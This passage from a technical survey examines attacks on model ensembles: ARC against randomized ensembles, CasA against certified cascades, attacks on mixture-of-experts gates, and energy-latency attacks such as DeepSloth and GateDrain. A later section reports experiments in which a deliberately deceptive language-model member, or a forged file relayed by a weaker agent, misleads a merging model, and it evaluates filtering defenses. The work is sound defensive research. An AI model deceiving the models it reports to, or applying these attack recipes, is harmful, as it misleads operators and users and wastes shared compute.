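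The same test would be valid for an ensemble that averages its members' scores. In this example the average score never drops below 0.19, and that ensemble withstands every permitted change. PGD on the average loss is a reasonable attack on the averaging rule, but the operator is using a different rule.

### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC (short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers"), works through the members one at a time:

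1. Start with the member that runs most often and make the change that best fools it.
2. For the next member, estimate how far the image is from its class boundary. If the boundary is within reach, tilt the current change towards it by enough to fool that member, and rescale the change to fit the budget.
3. Keep the new change unless it raises the ensemble's expected accuracy.
4. Continue through all the members. For neural networks, treat each member as linear near the current image, take a small step, and repeat.

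In the linear example, ARC first finds the change (−1, 0). Its candidate for the second member is roughly (−0.11, −0.99), which fools that member but makes the first one correct again, so the expected accuracy stays at 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if every linear member classifies the original input correctly and some permitted change fools at least one of them, ARC finds a change that lowers accuracy. They also prove that PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee.

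The table shows robust accuracy for BAT mixtures of two networks. The budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

| Dataset | One network, PGD | One network, ARC | Mixture, averaged PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 42.4% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 18.4% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
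| ImageNet | 24.3% | 21.0% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the mixture is less robust than its first network alone. They compare the first column with the last, which exaggerates the difference because ARC is also slightly stronger than PGD against a single network. When ARC is used against both, the mixture is one to two points less robust on three datasets and appears three points more robust on SVHN.

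The SVHN gain can't be real. The operator runs the first network about 90% of the time, and the second has 0% robust accuracy. On images where the first network can't be fooled, the attacker can still fool the second, so the expected accuracy is 90%. On the other images, the attacker can fool the first, so the expected accuracy is at most 10%. If the first network withstands attack on 49% of images, the mixture can score at most 0.9 × 49% + 0.1 × 51%, or about 49%. ARC must therefore have missed some changes that fool the mixture, so its figures are upper bounds too.

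BAT appeared robust because its second network resists adversarial examples made for the first. Under averaged PGD, the second network's gradient steered the attack away from changes that would have fooled the first. When the operator used the first network at least 80% of the time, attacking that network alone was more effective than any version of averaged PGD.

The discrepancy was even larger for DVERGE. With a random choice among three DVERGE members, accuracy at 8/255 was 43.4% under averaged PGD and 14.9% under ARC. Each member resisted about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others, so the members did differ, but each was easy to fool directly.

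### When black-box checks fail as well

Attacks that use only the outputs often expose masked gradients, but choosing a member at random for each query can defeat these attacks too. The scores vary between queries because different members may have produced them, so the attacker cannot tell whether a change to the input helped.

Boytsov and colleagues demonstrated this with networks they deliberately made deceptive. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data. The denoiser barely alters the image but ruins the gradients. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 classifiers. Square, AutoAttack's black-box component, uses random search.

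| System | Standard PGD | Square | PGD that bypasses the denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice among three | 89% | 74% | 3% |

Square immediately reveals the single network's weakness. The random choice among three seems to pass both tests but has almost no robustness. The comparison was just as misleading with lightly adversarially trained classifiers. Under AutoAttack, the single network kept 41.0% accuracy and the random choice 90.8%, an apparent gain of about 50 points. On examples computed without the denoiser, their accuracies were 15.2% and 18.2% respectively, a difference within the margin of error.

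AutoAttack's mode for randomised defences averages each gradient over 20 draws but leaves out the Square attack, so Boytsov and colleagues had to add it. The averaging works when the members' own gradients are sound. For a random choice among three adversarially trained networks with different architectures, ordinary PGD left 64–67% accuracy, well above the members' average of 30–52%, while AutoAttack left 29–47%.

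### When random choice helps in principle

A broken training method does not refute the general argument for random choice. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) show that the analysis must let both sides randomise, and that the game then always has approximate equilibria. In the linear example, the attacker could choose between (−1, 0) and (0, −1) by tossing a coin, and the defender could choose between the two members in the same way. Finding such strategies for real networks is hard. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) notes that several general methods would have to store every strategy either side had tried.

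For two members, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the error rates of the two members under the best possible attacks. Let q be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either member but no single change fools both. Random choice beats the better member if and only if

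q > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case the best policy is to run each member half the time, which gives an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2. Otherwise the operator should always run the better member. The result holds for any classifiers and any bounded set of permitted changes.

Let q be the share of images on which each member can be fooled but no single change fools both. If both members fail on 50% of images and q is 10%, an even random choice between them fails on 45%. If one fails on 50% and the other on 60%, the same q brings no gain over using the better member alone. In the BAT mixture on CIFAR-10, taking ARC's figures as exact, the first network fails on about 58% of images and the second on 100%, so q would have to exceed 42%. That is nearly three quarters of the images on which the first network can be fooled. Even if q included all of those images, robust accuracy would rise only from 42%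 to 50%. The BAT tests had seemed to show that a 90–10 split was the best policy, but the theorem rules it out as the only best one.

Designers should therefore look for members that are about equally strong and share few adversarial examples. The second condition is hard to meet because adversarial examples often transfer between models. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight ResNet-20 networks separately with adversarial training, each with a robust accuracy of about 62% under an ℓ₂ budget. Choosing among all eight at random added less than three percentage points. Their 2023 training method, BARRE, aims for equally strong members. Its mixtures were about as robust as single adversarially trained networks and leading deterministic ensembles, but took only a fraction of the computation. The main benefit may therefore be that they take less computation to run.

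### What a fair test must include

When the ensemble picks a member at random, the tester should run ARC, attack each member alone, and attack the average, then for each image keep the result that lowers expected accuracy the most. Ranking the results by average loss can select the wrong one, as the linear example shows. The tester must also run the same attacks on the single-network baseline, or part of the difference between it and the ensemble will come from the choice of attack.

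The test also has to specify how many tries the attacker gets. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) includes this number in its definition of robustness. A defence counts as effective if attacks succeed much less often with the same budget and number of tries, or need a much larger budget to succeed as often. Resubmitting the same image to a deterministic classifier doesn't change the result. But if the operator picks one of five members at random for each try, an altered image that fools only one member has a 20% chance of succeeding on a single try and an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

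CrossMax's reported results are ambiguous in a similar way, because its noise is also random. On CIFAR-100, Fort and Lakshminarayanan list 37.3% accuracy after the last stage of AutoAttack and 48.2% as the overall result. The lower figure probably counts an image as lost once any draw of the noise has led to an error, and the higher one probably comes from retesting the finished adversarial images with new noise. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker with one try, while the lower one is closer to the model's accuracy against a persistent attacker.

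An operator can avoid the problem of repeated tries by fixing the random draws in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over enough pre-drawn copies of a random classifier gives a deterministic classifier whose loss under attack is, with high probability, closely related to that of the random classifier. The number of copies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of changes available to the attacker. But the operator must then run all the copies on every input, which loses the saving in computation.

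A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to the input alters the answer. It doesn't depend on an attack, so useless gradients cannot make a defence look stronger than it is. *CEAR* (2026) uses certificates to compare combination rules. On MNIST, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the members' outputs) certified the most images at small budgets. At larger budgets, where the members were less confident, a rule that gives more weight to the stronger members did better.

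## Combination rules that add a weakness

A combination rule adds a weakness when the ensemble makes an error that the operator would have avoided by running one member alone, or when a single component can decide the answer. For example, some rules break the proof behind a certificate, which protects an ensemble only if that proof covers the combination rule as well as the members.

A combination rule that adds a weakness lowers R, the accuracy under every permitted change, sometimes below the best member's. A rule that hides a weakness by masking gradients barely changes R. Stronger attacks expose both faults, but dropping the rule improves robustness only if it added a weakness.

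### Cascades of certified classifiers

The cascade in the first section's table stops at the first member with high enough confidence. In 2018, Eric Wong and colleagues evaluated a version that runs its members in a fixed order and returns the first class that a member can certify, along with the certificate. If no member can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last member's answer without a certificate. Each member after the first trains only on images that the earlier ones could not certify, so every new member seems to extend the coverage. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a system both classifies correctly and certifies.

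A classifier F has sound certificates if, for every input x that it certifies,

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The condition concerns only the answer at x′, whether or not F can also certify x′. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a cascade can issue false certificates even if every member's certificates are sound.

The proof is a counterexample with two members. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the inputs are points on a line, the budget is 1, and every input in the relevant region is a cat. The first member classifies inputs below 2 as "cat" and inputs above 2 as "dog". The second does the same with its boundary at 4. Each member certifies an input when the input is more than 1 away from that member's boundary, so each member's certificates are sound.

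| | At x = 2.5 | At x′ = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First member | dog, no certificate (boundary 0.5 away) | dog, certified (boundary 1.2 away) |
| Second member | cat, certified (boundary 1.5 away) | cat, no certificate (boundary 0.8 away) |
| Cascade | cat, certified | dog, certified |

At 2.5, the first member cannot certify its wrong answer, so the cascade moves to the second member and returns "cat" with a certificate. That certificate should hold for every point up to 3.5. But at 3.2, the first member can certify "dog", so the cascade returns that instead. The cascade's certificate at 2.5 is therefore false, although neither member issued a false one. The second member alone would have answered "cat" at both points, but its certificate covers only its own answer, not whether the first member stays uncertified.

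A cascade can also fail on an image that the first member classifies correctly and certifies. The certificate guarantees that the first member gives the same answer for every altered copy within the budget, but not that the member can certify every copy. If it can't certify a copy, the cascade passes that copy to a later member, which may misclassify it.

### How CasA attacks a cascade

Mangal and colleagues turned the proof into an attack called CasA ("cascade attack"). Let cₘ(x) be 1 if member m certifies its answer on x and 0 otherwise.

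1. Record the cascade's answer y on the original image. List every member that gives a different answer there, and add the last member whatever its answer.
2. For each listed member i except the last, search within the budget for the change δ that maximises cᵢ(x + δ) + Σₖ<ᵢ (1 − cₖ(x + δ)). At the maximum, member i has a certificate and every earlier member has none, so the cascade returns member i's answer.
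3. For the last member, replace the first term with a loss that rises as its answer moves away from y. The last member needs no certificate, because the cascade falls back on it anyway.
4. Stop as soon as the complete cascade gives an answer other than y.

The objective in step 2 has no term for the wrong class because it doesn't need one. If member i certifies the altered image, soundness means that it gives the same answer on the original, and step 1 has already established that this answer is not y. Likewise, CasA can skip members that answer y on the original image, because no permitted change lets them certify any other answer.

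Certificates are slow to compute, and their 0-or-1 values give PGD no useful gradient, so CasA uses stand-ins. It raises member i's logit for the class that member currently predicts and pushes the earlier members towards equal scores for all classes, which brings the image close to their boundaries. On one MNIST cascade, the stand-ins cut the time for 32 images from 4.34 minutes to 0.06. They left accuracy at 7.7%, compared with 4.9% when the attack used the certificates themselves, so the main results probably understate the damage a little.

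Mangal and colleagues ran CasA with 100 steps on 15 cascades that Wong's team had trained. The table shows six of them.

| Dataset and budget | Best member, certified accuracy | Cascade, reported certified accuracy | Correct, certified images with an adversarial example | Cascade, accuracy under CasA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
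| MNIST, total length 1.58 | 43.5% | 75.6% | 44.7% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 20.6% | 28.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% |

The cascade in the first row had a reported certified accuracy of 96.3% (the abstract gives 97%), but its accuracy under attack was 11.2%. Its first member was also its best, with 95.5% certified accuracy, so the later members added less than one percentage point. CasA defeated the cascade on about 85% of all test images. The first member had correctly certified nearly all of these, so an operator who ran it alone would have had a valid guarantee on them.

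The later members probably do so much harm on MNIST because they trained only on images the first member could not certify. An equal vote among the same members was 62% accurate on unaltered images, while the first member alone was 99% accurate. Once the attack removes the first member's certificate, the later members decide the answer, and they are often wrong even on unaltered images.

Mangal and colleagues also write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the best member's certified accuracy. Their figures support this only for MNIST, where it is true of seven cascades out of eight. On CIFAR-10, all seven cascades scored higher under attack than their best member's certified accuracy. Accuracy under CasA is an upper bound on a cascade's robust accuracy, while a sound certified accuracy is a lower bound on the member's, so the CIFAR-10 results don't show that those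 cascades are more robust. For the seven MNIST cascades, the upper bound is below the best member's lower bound, so those cascades are less robust than that member.

All 15 cascades had false certificates, so the certified accuracies Wong's team reported for them are invalid. A cascade could issue sound certificates by requiring every member to certify the same class, because whichever member classified an altered image would then return that class. But it would certify no more images than its weakest member. Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote with sound certificates instead.

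### Separate attacks on the gate and the members

In an ensemble with a gate, an attacker may be able to cause an error just by changing the weights the gate gives the members. The literature calls such a system a mixture of experts. The experts are the members, and the gate is often called a router. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked the gate and the members separately. (This is not the team that attacked CrossMax.) Their system for CIFAR-10 has four ResNet-18 members and a single-layer gate that sends each image to one member.

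With gₘ(x) as the gate's weight for member m and pₘ(x) as that member's output, the three attacks try to make the following combinations wrong:

- whole system: Σₘ gₘ(x + δ) pₘ(x + δ)
- members only: Σₘ gₘ(x) pₘ(x + δ)
- gate only: Σₘ gₘ(x + δ) pₘ(x)

The attacker uses these formulas only to find δ. The perturbed image then goes through the complete system, including the gate and the members. The table gives the accuracy that remained at a budget of 8/255. The last two rows are for RT-ER, a training method that Zhang and colleagues propose.

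| Training and attack | Unaltered images | Whole system | Members only | Gate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, PGD | 92.1% | 52.5% | 3.1% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary, AutoAttack | 92.1% | 14.3% | 3.0% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 79.1% | 53.7% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| RT-ER, PGD | 77.8% | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.3% |
| RT-ER, AutoAttack | 75.9% | 54.4% | 57.9% | 54.8% |

For the ordinary system, attacking the whole left 52.5% accuracy, while attacking only the members left 3.1%. An attacker with full knowledge can ignore the gate, so robust accuracy is at most 3.1%, and the 52.5% figure came from a poor search. A gate can therefore make a system look more robust than it is, as well as add a weakness. The gate's hard selection of a single member blocks gradients, but this explains only a small part of the difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this selection with a smooth weighting during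 the attack, accuracy fell from 52.5% to 46.0%.

They conclude that the members are much more vulnerable than the gate. That is true of the ordinary system, but the gate-only attack is limited because it treats the members' outputs as fixed. If all four members classify the original image correctly, no change of weights can make the combination wrong, which gives the search little guidance. The ranking also reverses with RT-ER, which makes the members harder to fool. Attacking the gate then does more damage than attacking the members, and under AutoAttack it does almost as much as attacking the whole system.

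A gate can undo the protection that its members gain from adversarial training. Between the 80th and 90th passes through the training data during adversarial training, accuracy on altered images fell by more than ten percentage points, and accuracy on unaltered images by more than twenty. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the gate, which began sending altered images to a different member. Adversarial training mainly improves the member that the gate selects, so the others can remain weak. RT-ER adds a penalty if the attack changes the output of the member with the second-largest weight, to make the most likely replacement robust too. This raised accuracy under the whole-system PGD attack from 53.7% to 69.1%.

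A bound in the same study separates the two sources of error. If every output lies between 0 and 1, the score for the correct class changes by at most

Σₘ [ rₘ + gₘ(x) Lₘ ] · ‖δ‖

where Lₘ is the most that member m's output can change per unit of change in the image, and rₘ is the same for its weight. A member's own sensitivity counts only in proportion to its current weight. The gate's sensitivity counts in full for every member, even one with no weight at present, because the gate might switch to it.

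Zhang and colleagues derive a certified radius from this bound, but the radius does not apply to the systems they tested. A gate that selects one member jumps from 0 to 1 at the switching point, so no finite rₘ exists. The derivation also accounts for the fall in the correct class's score but not for a simultaneous rise in a rival's, so the radius can be about twice as large as it should be.

The paper's final design averages two mixtures, giving the ordinary one 30% of the weight and the robust one 70%. Accuracy was 33.6% when AutoAttack targeted the whole system, but only 14.3% when an attack targeted the ordinary mixture alone. If the ordinary mixture gives a wrong class a probability of 1, the robust mixture's probability for the correct class must exceed its probability for that wrong class by more than 0.43 (0.3/0.7) for the system to classify the input correctly. An averaged ensemble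 can fail in the same way when a minority of its members are confident and wrong. Training the two mixtures together raised accuracy to 54.6% under the attack on the whole system and 45.6% under the attack on the ordinary mixture. The paper's headline comparison uses the attack on the whole system, but the lower figure is the better estimate of robustness.

### Two defences that rely on a gate

Defenders argue that a gate removes the single point of failure. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) trained nine ResNet-18 members, one on unaltered images, four on one-step attacks and four on PGD. They then trained all nine together with a gate that always gives every member some weight, so the others can compensate when an attack fools a few. On CIFAR-10, the system scored 91.2% on unaltered images and 64.2% under 100 steps of PGD with three restarts at 8/255. A single adversarially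 trained ResNet-18 scored 88.0% and 58.1%.

Their attack's gradients ran through the gate and the members together, so their tests did include the gate. However, they did not attack the gate alone or the members alone. This matters because, in Zhang and colleagues' results, a joint gradient attack on a gated system missed most of the errors that a members-only attack found. They also ran neither AutoAttack nor any attack that uses only the outputs. Their "adaptive" attack averages the gradient over one random draw, but the finished system contains no randomness, so the attack is ordinary PGD.

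The attack also looks weak on undefended networks. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers kept 37% to 47% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, but the ordinary ensembles in Cai and colleagues' table scored at most 3.2% at about a third of the perturbation budget. Under the one-step attack, one undefended network's accuracy fell from 93% to 52% at a budget of 0.01, then only to 51% at 0.02. Something other than the budget seems to cause most of that drop, perhaps a mismatch between the attack's pixel range and the rescaled images the networks receive.

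One result favours the defence. When Meymani and Razavi-Far doubled the attack steps from 50 to 100 on the SVHN house numbers, the accuracy of ADVMoE, an earlier gated defence, fell from 42.7% to 8.3%, while their own system lost only 0.1 points. Their attack can therefore expose at least some weak systems, but 64.2% is still an upper bound, and probably a loose one.

Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, use disagreement between members as the gate. A first layer of 16 networks classifies the image, and the gate computes

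J(x) = H(p̄(x)) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ(x))

where H is entropy and p̄ is the members' average output. If J is below a threshold, the system returns the first layer's average. Otherwise it sends the image to four specialists, which trained on images that the first layer had passed on. The hope is that an attack on the first layer makes its members disagree and so diverts the altered image to the specialists. But J is zero whenever all members give the same probabilities, right or wrong, so the gate can't detect a shared vulnerability. In one test with strongly altered images, the gate accepted 22% of them, and the first layer misclassified half of those.

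Under a ten-step attack, the routed system scored 63.0%, compared with 24.0% for a plain average of all 20 networks. This comparison is biased towards the routed system, because the attack on it kept following the gradient of the layer that had handled the original image, even after the altered image would have gone to the other layer. The attack on the average followed the true gradient throughout. Jung and Lau say that their evaluations do not certify robustness against an adaptive attack on the complete routing system, and they leave attacks that update the route to future work. Such an attack could look for an image on which the first layer's members agree on the same wrong class, or push an image that the first layer classifies correctly to specialists that misclassify it.

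### Language models that merge other models' answers

In a mixture of agents, several language models answer a question, and another model reads their answers and writes the final one. That last model is the combination rule, and unlike a vote, it sets no fixed limit on how much one member can influence the result.

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measures what happens when one member of a mixture deliberately misleads the others. Its mixtures have two layers of three models each, followed by a merging model. The first test used AlpacaEval, in which a judging model compares answers to 805 open-ended questions with answers from GPT-4. After an adjustment for length, the mixture with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the merging model won 49.2% of these comparisons, while Llama 3.1 70B alone won 38.1%. One deceptive member in the second layer lowered the mixture's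 score to 37.9%, slightly below that of Llama 3.1 70B alone.

The second test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages that the merging model could not see. With the passage split among the members, a mixture of honest members scored 92.8% and a mixture with one deceptive member scored 44.3%. The merging model scored 37.9% without any help. When every member had the whole passage, accuracy fell less, from 98.2% to 71.8% with an 8-billion-parameter merging model, from 97.4% to 87.8% with 70 billion parameters, and from 99.0% to 91.8% with 405 billion. Larger merging models reduced the damage here but not on the open-ended questions.

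The experimenters gave the honest members the correct answers, so the honest mixtures' high scores are weak evidence of reading comprehension. This setup does make the effect of the combination rule easy to see. Two of the three models reporting to the merging model had the correct answer, so a majority vote among them would have been right every time. Misleading content also did more harm than missing content. Accuracy rose by 15 to 45 percentage points when Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive member along with its part of the passage.

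Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested an even simpler chain, in which one worker model reads a record and reports to a merging model. They used five merging models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. With an honest worker, the merging models gave no wrong answers in 780 trials. With a corrupted worker, they were wrong in 94.7% to 98.0% of trials, depending on the model. When the merging models could also read the original record, they again gave no wrong answers, even though the worker was still corrupted.

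These error rates reflect a design that gave the worker control of the answer, rather than poor judgement by the merging model. The questions concerned invented facts, and the merging model had a single report and nothing to compare it with, so even a perfect reasoner would have had little reason to doubt it.

Wang and Mannby found a smaller effect in deployed coding agents. They placed a forged record among genuine files and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, questions about the contents. Claude Opus 5 adopted the false claim in 1 of 180 trials when it read the files itself, and in 75 when it relied on a report from the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It never did so when another copy of Opus 5 wrote the report. Haiku 4.5 alone adopted the claim in 136 trials, so the combined system did better than its weakest member, contrary to the paper's title. The result also depends on the forgery,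 since Opus 5 adopted the claim from another one in 175 trials when it read the files itself, and delegation made almost no difference.

### Corrupted members and altered inputs

An attacker who alters the input must find one change within the perturbation budget that defeats the combination, while every member works as designed. If the attacker instead controls a corrupted member, they can choose its output directly, with no perturbation budget, and may leave the input unchanged. This attack doesn't depend on shared vulnerabilities, because the other members receive nothing unusual unless they read the corrupted member's output.

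An altered input and a corrupted member can occur together. In the Claude Code experiment, the attacker altered only a file, but once the weaker model had accepted the forgery, its report affected the stronger model much as a corrupted member's would. An attacker can also combine the two deliberately. To defeat a vote of five members between two classes, an altered image has to fool three of them, or only two of the other four if the attacker already controls one.

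| Remedy | Against an altered input | Against a corrupted member |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of the members and the gate | makes harmful changes harder to find | no effect on the corrupted member's output |
| Sound certificates for the complete rule | rule out any harmful change within the budget | valid only if the proof allows for false outputs from that member |
| A vote, which limits each member's influence | helps if most members resist the change | helps if the honest members can outvote the corrupted ones |
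| Removing answers that differ from the majority | can remove the only correct answer | helps if corrupted members are a minority |
| Showing the merging model the original source | no help if the attacker altered that source | lets the merging model check the report |

Wolf and colleagues tested several filters. The simplest converts the three answers that reach the merging model into vectors, sorts them into two clusters and discards the smaller cluster. This filter raised accuracy on the split passages from 44% to 82%, compared with 92% for an honest mixture, and restored the full score on the open-ended questions. With three answers, it always discards at least one, even when all the members are honest. It would also discard the honest answer if two of the three members were corrupted and agreed with each other.

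Another filter runs the merging model on different subsets of the three answers and takes a majority vote over the results. It reached only 61%. Three answers form seven non-empty subsets, and the deceptive answer is in four of them. If the merging model follows the deceptive answer whenever it is present, the vote is wrong by four to three.

For Claude Code and similar systems, it may be enough to make the stronger model more careful. In a test with 40 trials per condition, the system adopted the false claim 15 times without a defence, 3 times when the weaker model had to quote the original record, and once when a checking model was only warned that the files might be unreliable. Wang and Mannby found no statistically significant difference between the two defences. The stronger model made no errors when it had to read the record itself, but that way the operator loses much of the saving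 from delegating the reading to a cheaper model.

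## Attacks that make the ensemble expensive to run

An attacker can do damage by sending inputs that take far more computation than usual. The answers can all stay correct, so an operator who monitors only accuracy may not notice. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) traces this line of work to "sponge examples", inputs designed to use as much time or energy as possible. One of them made Microsoft's Azure translation service respond 6,000 times more slowly. The attacker may want to drain a battery, inflate a bill, or delay other people's requests.

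An attacker can do little to increase the computation used by an ensemble that runs every member on every input, because each input takes about the same amount. The natural targets are systems that save computation by stopping early on easy inputs, such as cascades.

### What hostile inputs cost

Suppose an ensemble has M members that take equal computation. A share s of ordinary inputs stops after the first member, and the rest run all M. The average number of members per input is

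C₀ = s + (1 − s)M = M − s(M − 1)

With five members and s = 80%, the system runs 1.8 members per input instead of 5. Now let a share h of the traffic be hostile, and assume that every hostile input runs all the members:

C(h) = (1 − h)C₀ + hM = M − (1 − h) · s(M − 1)

Early stopping saves s(M − 1) member runs per input, and if 10% of inputs are hostile, 10% of that saving is lost. At worst, the average number of members run per input rises by a factor of M/C₀, which is 2.8 here. This factor is larger for more efficient systems. If 95% of ordinary inputs stop after one member, the average is 1.2 members, and an attack can raise it by a factor of 4.2.

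Response time can rise much more than computation, because requests have to queue. Let Λ requests arrive per second, and let the hardware complete μ member runs per second, so that it can answer μ/C requests per second. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and random service times, the average response time is

T = 1 / (μ/C − Λ) = C / (μ − ΛC)

To keep this at or below a target T*, the provider needs a capacity of

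μ ≥ C(h) · (Λ + 1/T*)

The table applies these formulas to the five-member example, with 100 requests per second and a target of 50 milliseconds. The last column is for a provider that bought just enough capacity for ordinary traffic, 216 member runs per second.

| Hostile share | Members per input | Capacity needed for 50 ms | Response time at a capacity of 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | 216 | 50 ms |
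| 5% | 1.96 | 235 | 98 ms |
| 10% | 2.12 | 254 | 530 ms |
| 25% | 2.60 | 312 | grows without limit |
| 100% | 5.00 | 600 | grows without limit |

When 10% of requests are hostile, computation rises by 18% and response time rises more than tenfold. Above about 11%, the queue keeps growing for as long as the attack lasts. The number of requests per second is the same in every row, so limiting request volume would not help. To guarantee a response time of 50 milliseconds whatever requests arrive, the provider needs a capacity of 600, as much as if it ran all five members every time. Early stopping would still save energy on ordinary traffic, but it would not reduce the amount of hardware needed.

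### DeepSloth

*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) was the first to demonstrate this kind of attack on networks with several exits. Such a network has small classifiers attached to its inner layers and stops at the first one that is confident enough, so it is in effect a cascade inside a single network. Earlier that year, the ILFO attack had targeted networks that skip layers on easy inputs.

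To compare networks, Hong and colleagues plotted the share of images that had exited against the share of the full computation used. The area under this curve, which they call efficacy, is close to 1 if most images exit very early and 0 if none exit early. Ordinary attacks did not reliably lower it. On one network, a PGD attack on the exits' average loss raised efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82, because a confident wrong answer also stops the computation.

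Their attack, DeepSloth, instead uses PGD to make every exit as unsure as possible. It minimises

Σᵢ CE(Fᵢ(x + v), u)

where Fᵢ is the output of exit i, v is the change to the image, CE is the usual classification loss, and u gives every class the same probability. With a budget of 0.03, DeepSloth removed 90–100% of the efficacy on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a network based on the VGG-16 architecture fell from 0.77 to 0.01, and its accuracy from 88% to 13%. A variant designed to preserve the answers kept 81% accuracy with an efficacy of 0.02, so the attacker can choose whether to cause errors as well.

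Hong and colleagues also split a network between a small device and a cloud server, with the first exit on the device. Their attack raised the share of images that the device sent to the cloud from 5% to 96% on CIFAR-10, and from 67% to almost 100% on Tiny ImageNet. The average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds, from 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on Tiny ImageNet. In their abstract, Hong and colleagues describe this as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in latency. Gu, Gao and colleagues point out in their September 2026 survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that this range compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker spends on each image. Compared with the original delay, the increase is about 22-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet.

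Hong and colleagues' attack used 30 PGD steps per image, which take more computation than the attack makes the victim waste. A single change that works on all images avoids this per-image computation, but it lowered efficacy by at most 21%. The attack also transferred poorly between architectures. Examples made on one architecture lowered another's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, while examples made on the second lowered the first's only from 0.89 to 0.87.

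The next table shows the results of adversarial training on the VGG-16 network. Each cell gives efficacy, then accuracy, and the rows differ in the examples used to train the exits.

| Training examples | Unaltered images | Under DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 0.77 / 89% | 0.01 / 13% |
| PGD | 0.61 / 72% | 0.33 / 70% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 / 72% | 0.44 / 67% |
| PGD and DeepSloth | 0.61 / 73% | 0.33 / 70% |

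Training on PGD examples protected the answers almost completely, but the attack still removed nearly half of the remaining efficacy. This training also made the network less efficient on ordinary images. Training on DeepSloth examples preserved more efficacy but gave less protection against errors. Under PGD averaged over the exits, that network kept 14% accuracy, compared with 23% for the one trained on PGD examples.

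### Later attacks and the shared queue

Researchers have since slowed multi-exit language models as well, by up to five times according to the survey by Gu and colleagues. The survey's evidence on adversarial training as a defence is mixed. One study of three early-exit mechanisms found that adversarial training failed. In another study, it brought an attacked model's average exit back from layer 11.5 to the normal level of about layer 6, but lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 8 to 18 percentage points.

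*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an ensemble of separate models. It attacks a cascade of two image classifiers, a small one on the user's device and a large one in the cloud. The device answers if the small model's top class leads the runner-up by a large enough margin, and otherwise sends the image to the cloud. The small model takes 1.3 milliseconds to run and the large one takes 27.4. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, which is 2.16 times as many.

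The cloud model's queue turned this into a much larger delay for everyone else. In the main simulation, the slowest 1% of ordinary requests took 10.46 times as long. Across four arrival patterns, the factor ranged from 2.26 to 12.8. The delay under attack was always 1.6 to 1.7 seconds, probably because the queue holds at most 64 requests, which take about 1.75 seconds to process. The factor therefore depends mostly on how short the delay was before the attack.

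Gu and colleagues derive the hostile share at which demand reaches the cloud's capacity. If ordinary requests go to the cloud with probability q_b and hostile ones with probability q_a, it is

h* = (μ/Λ − q_b) / (q_a − q_b)

where μ is now the number of requests that the cloud can process per second. At 50 requests per second and a capacity of 36.5, h* is about 50%. This system had more spare capacity than the five-member example above, so it could tolerate a much larger hostile share.

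An attacker may not need access to the model. In one version of the attack, the attacker tries up to 30 random changes per image and observes only whether the image went to the cloud, which the response time could reveal. Gu and colleagues tested twelve defences that clean the image first, including JPEG compression and blurring, and attacks adapted to them still sent at least 99.8% of images to the cloud.

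### Pushing a router towards its expensive model

A language-model router reads each query and sends it to either a cheap or an expensive model. Unlike a cascade, it chooses before either model runs. If the cheap model's cost is negligible and half of ordinary queries go to the expensive one, an attack that sends every query to the expensive model doubles the bill.

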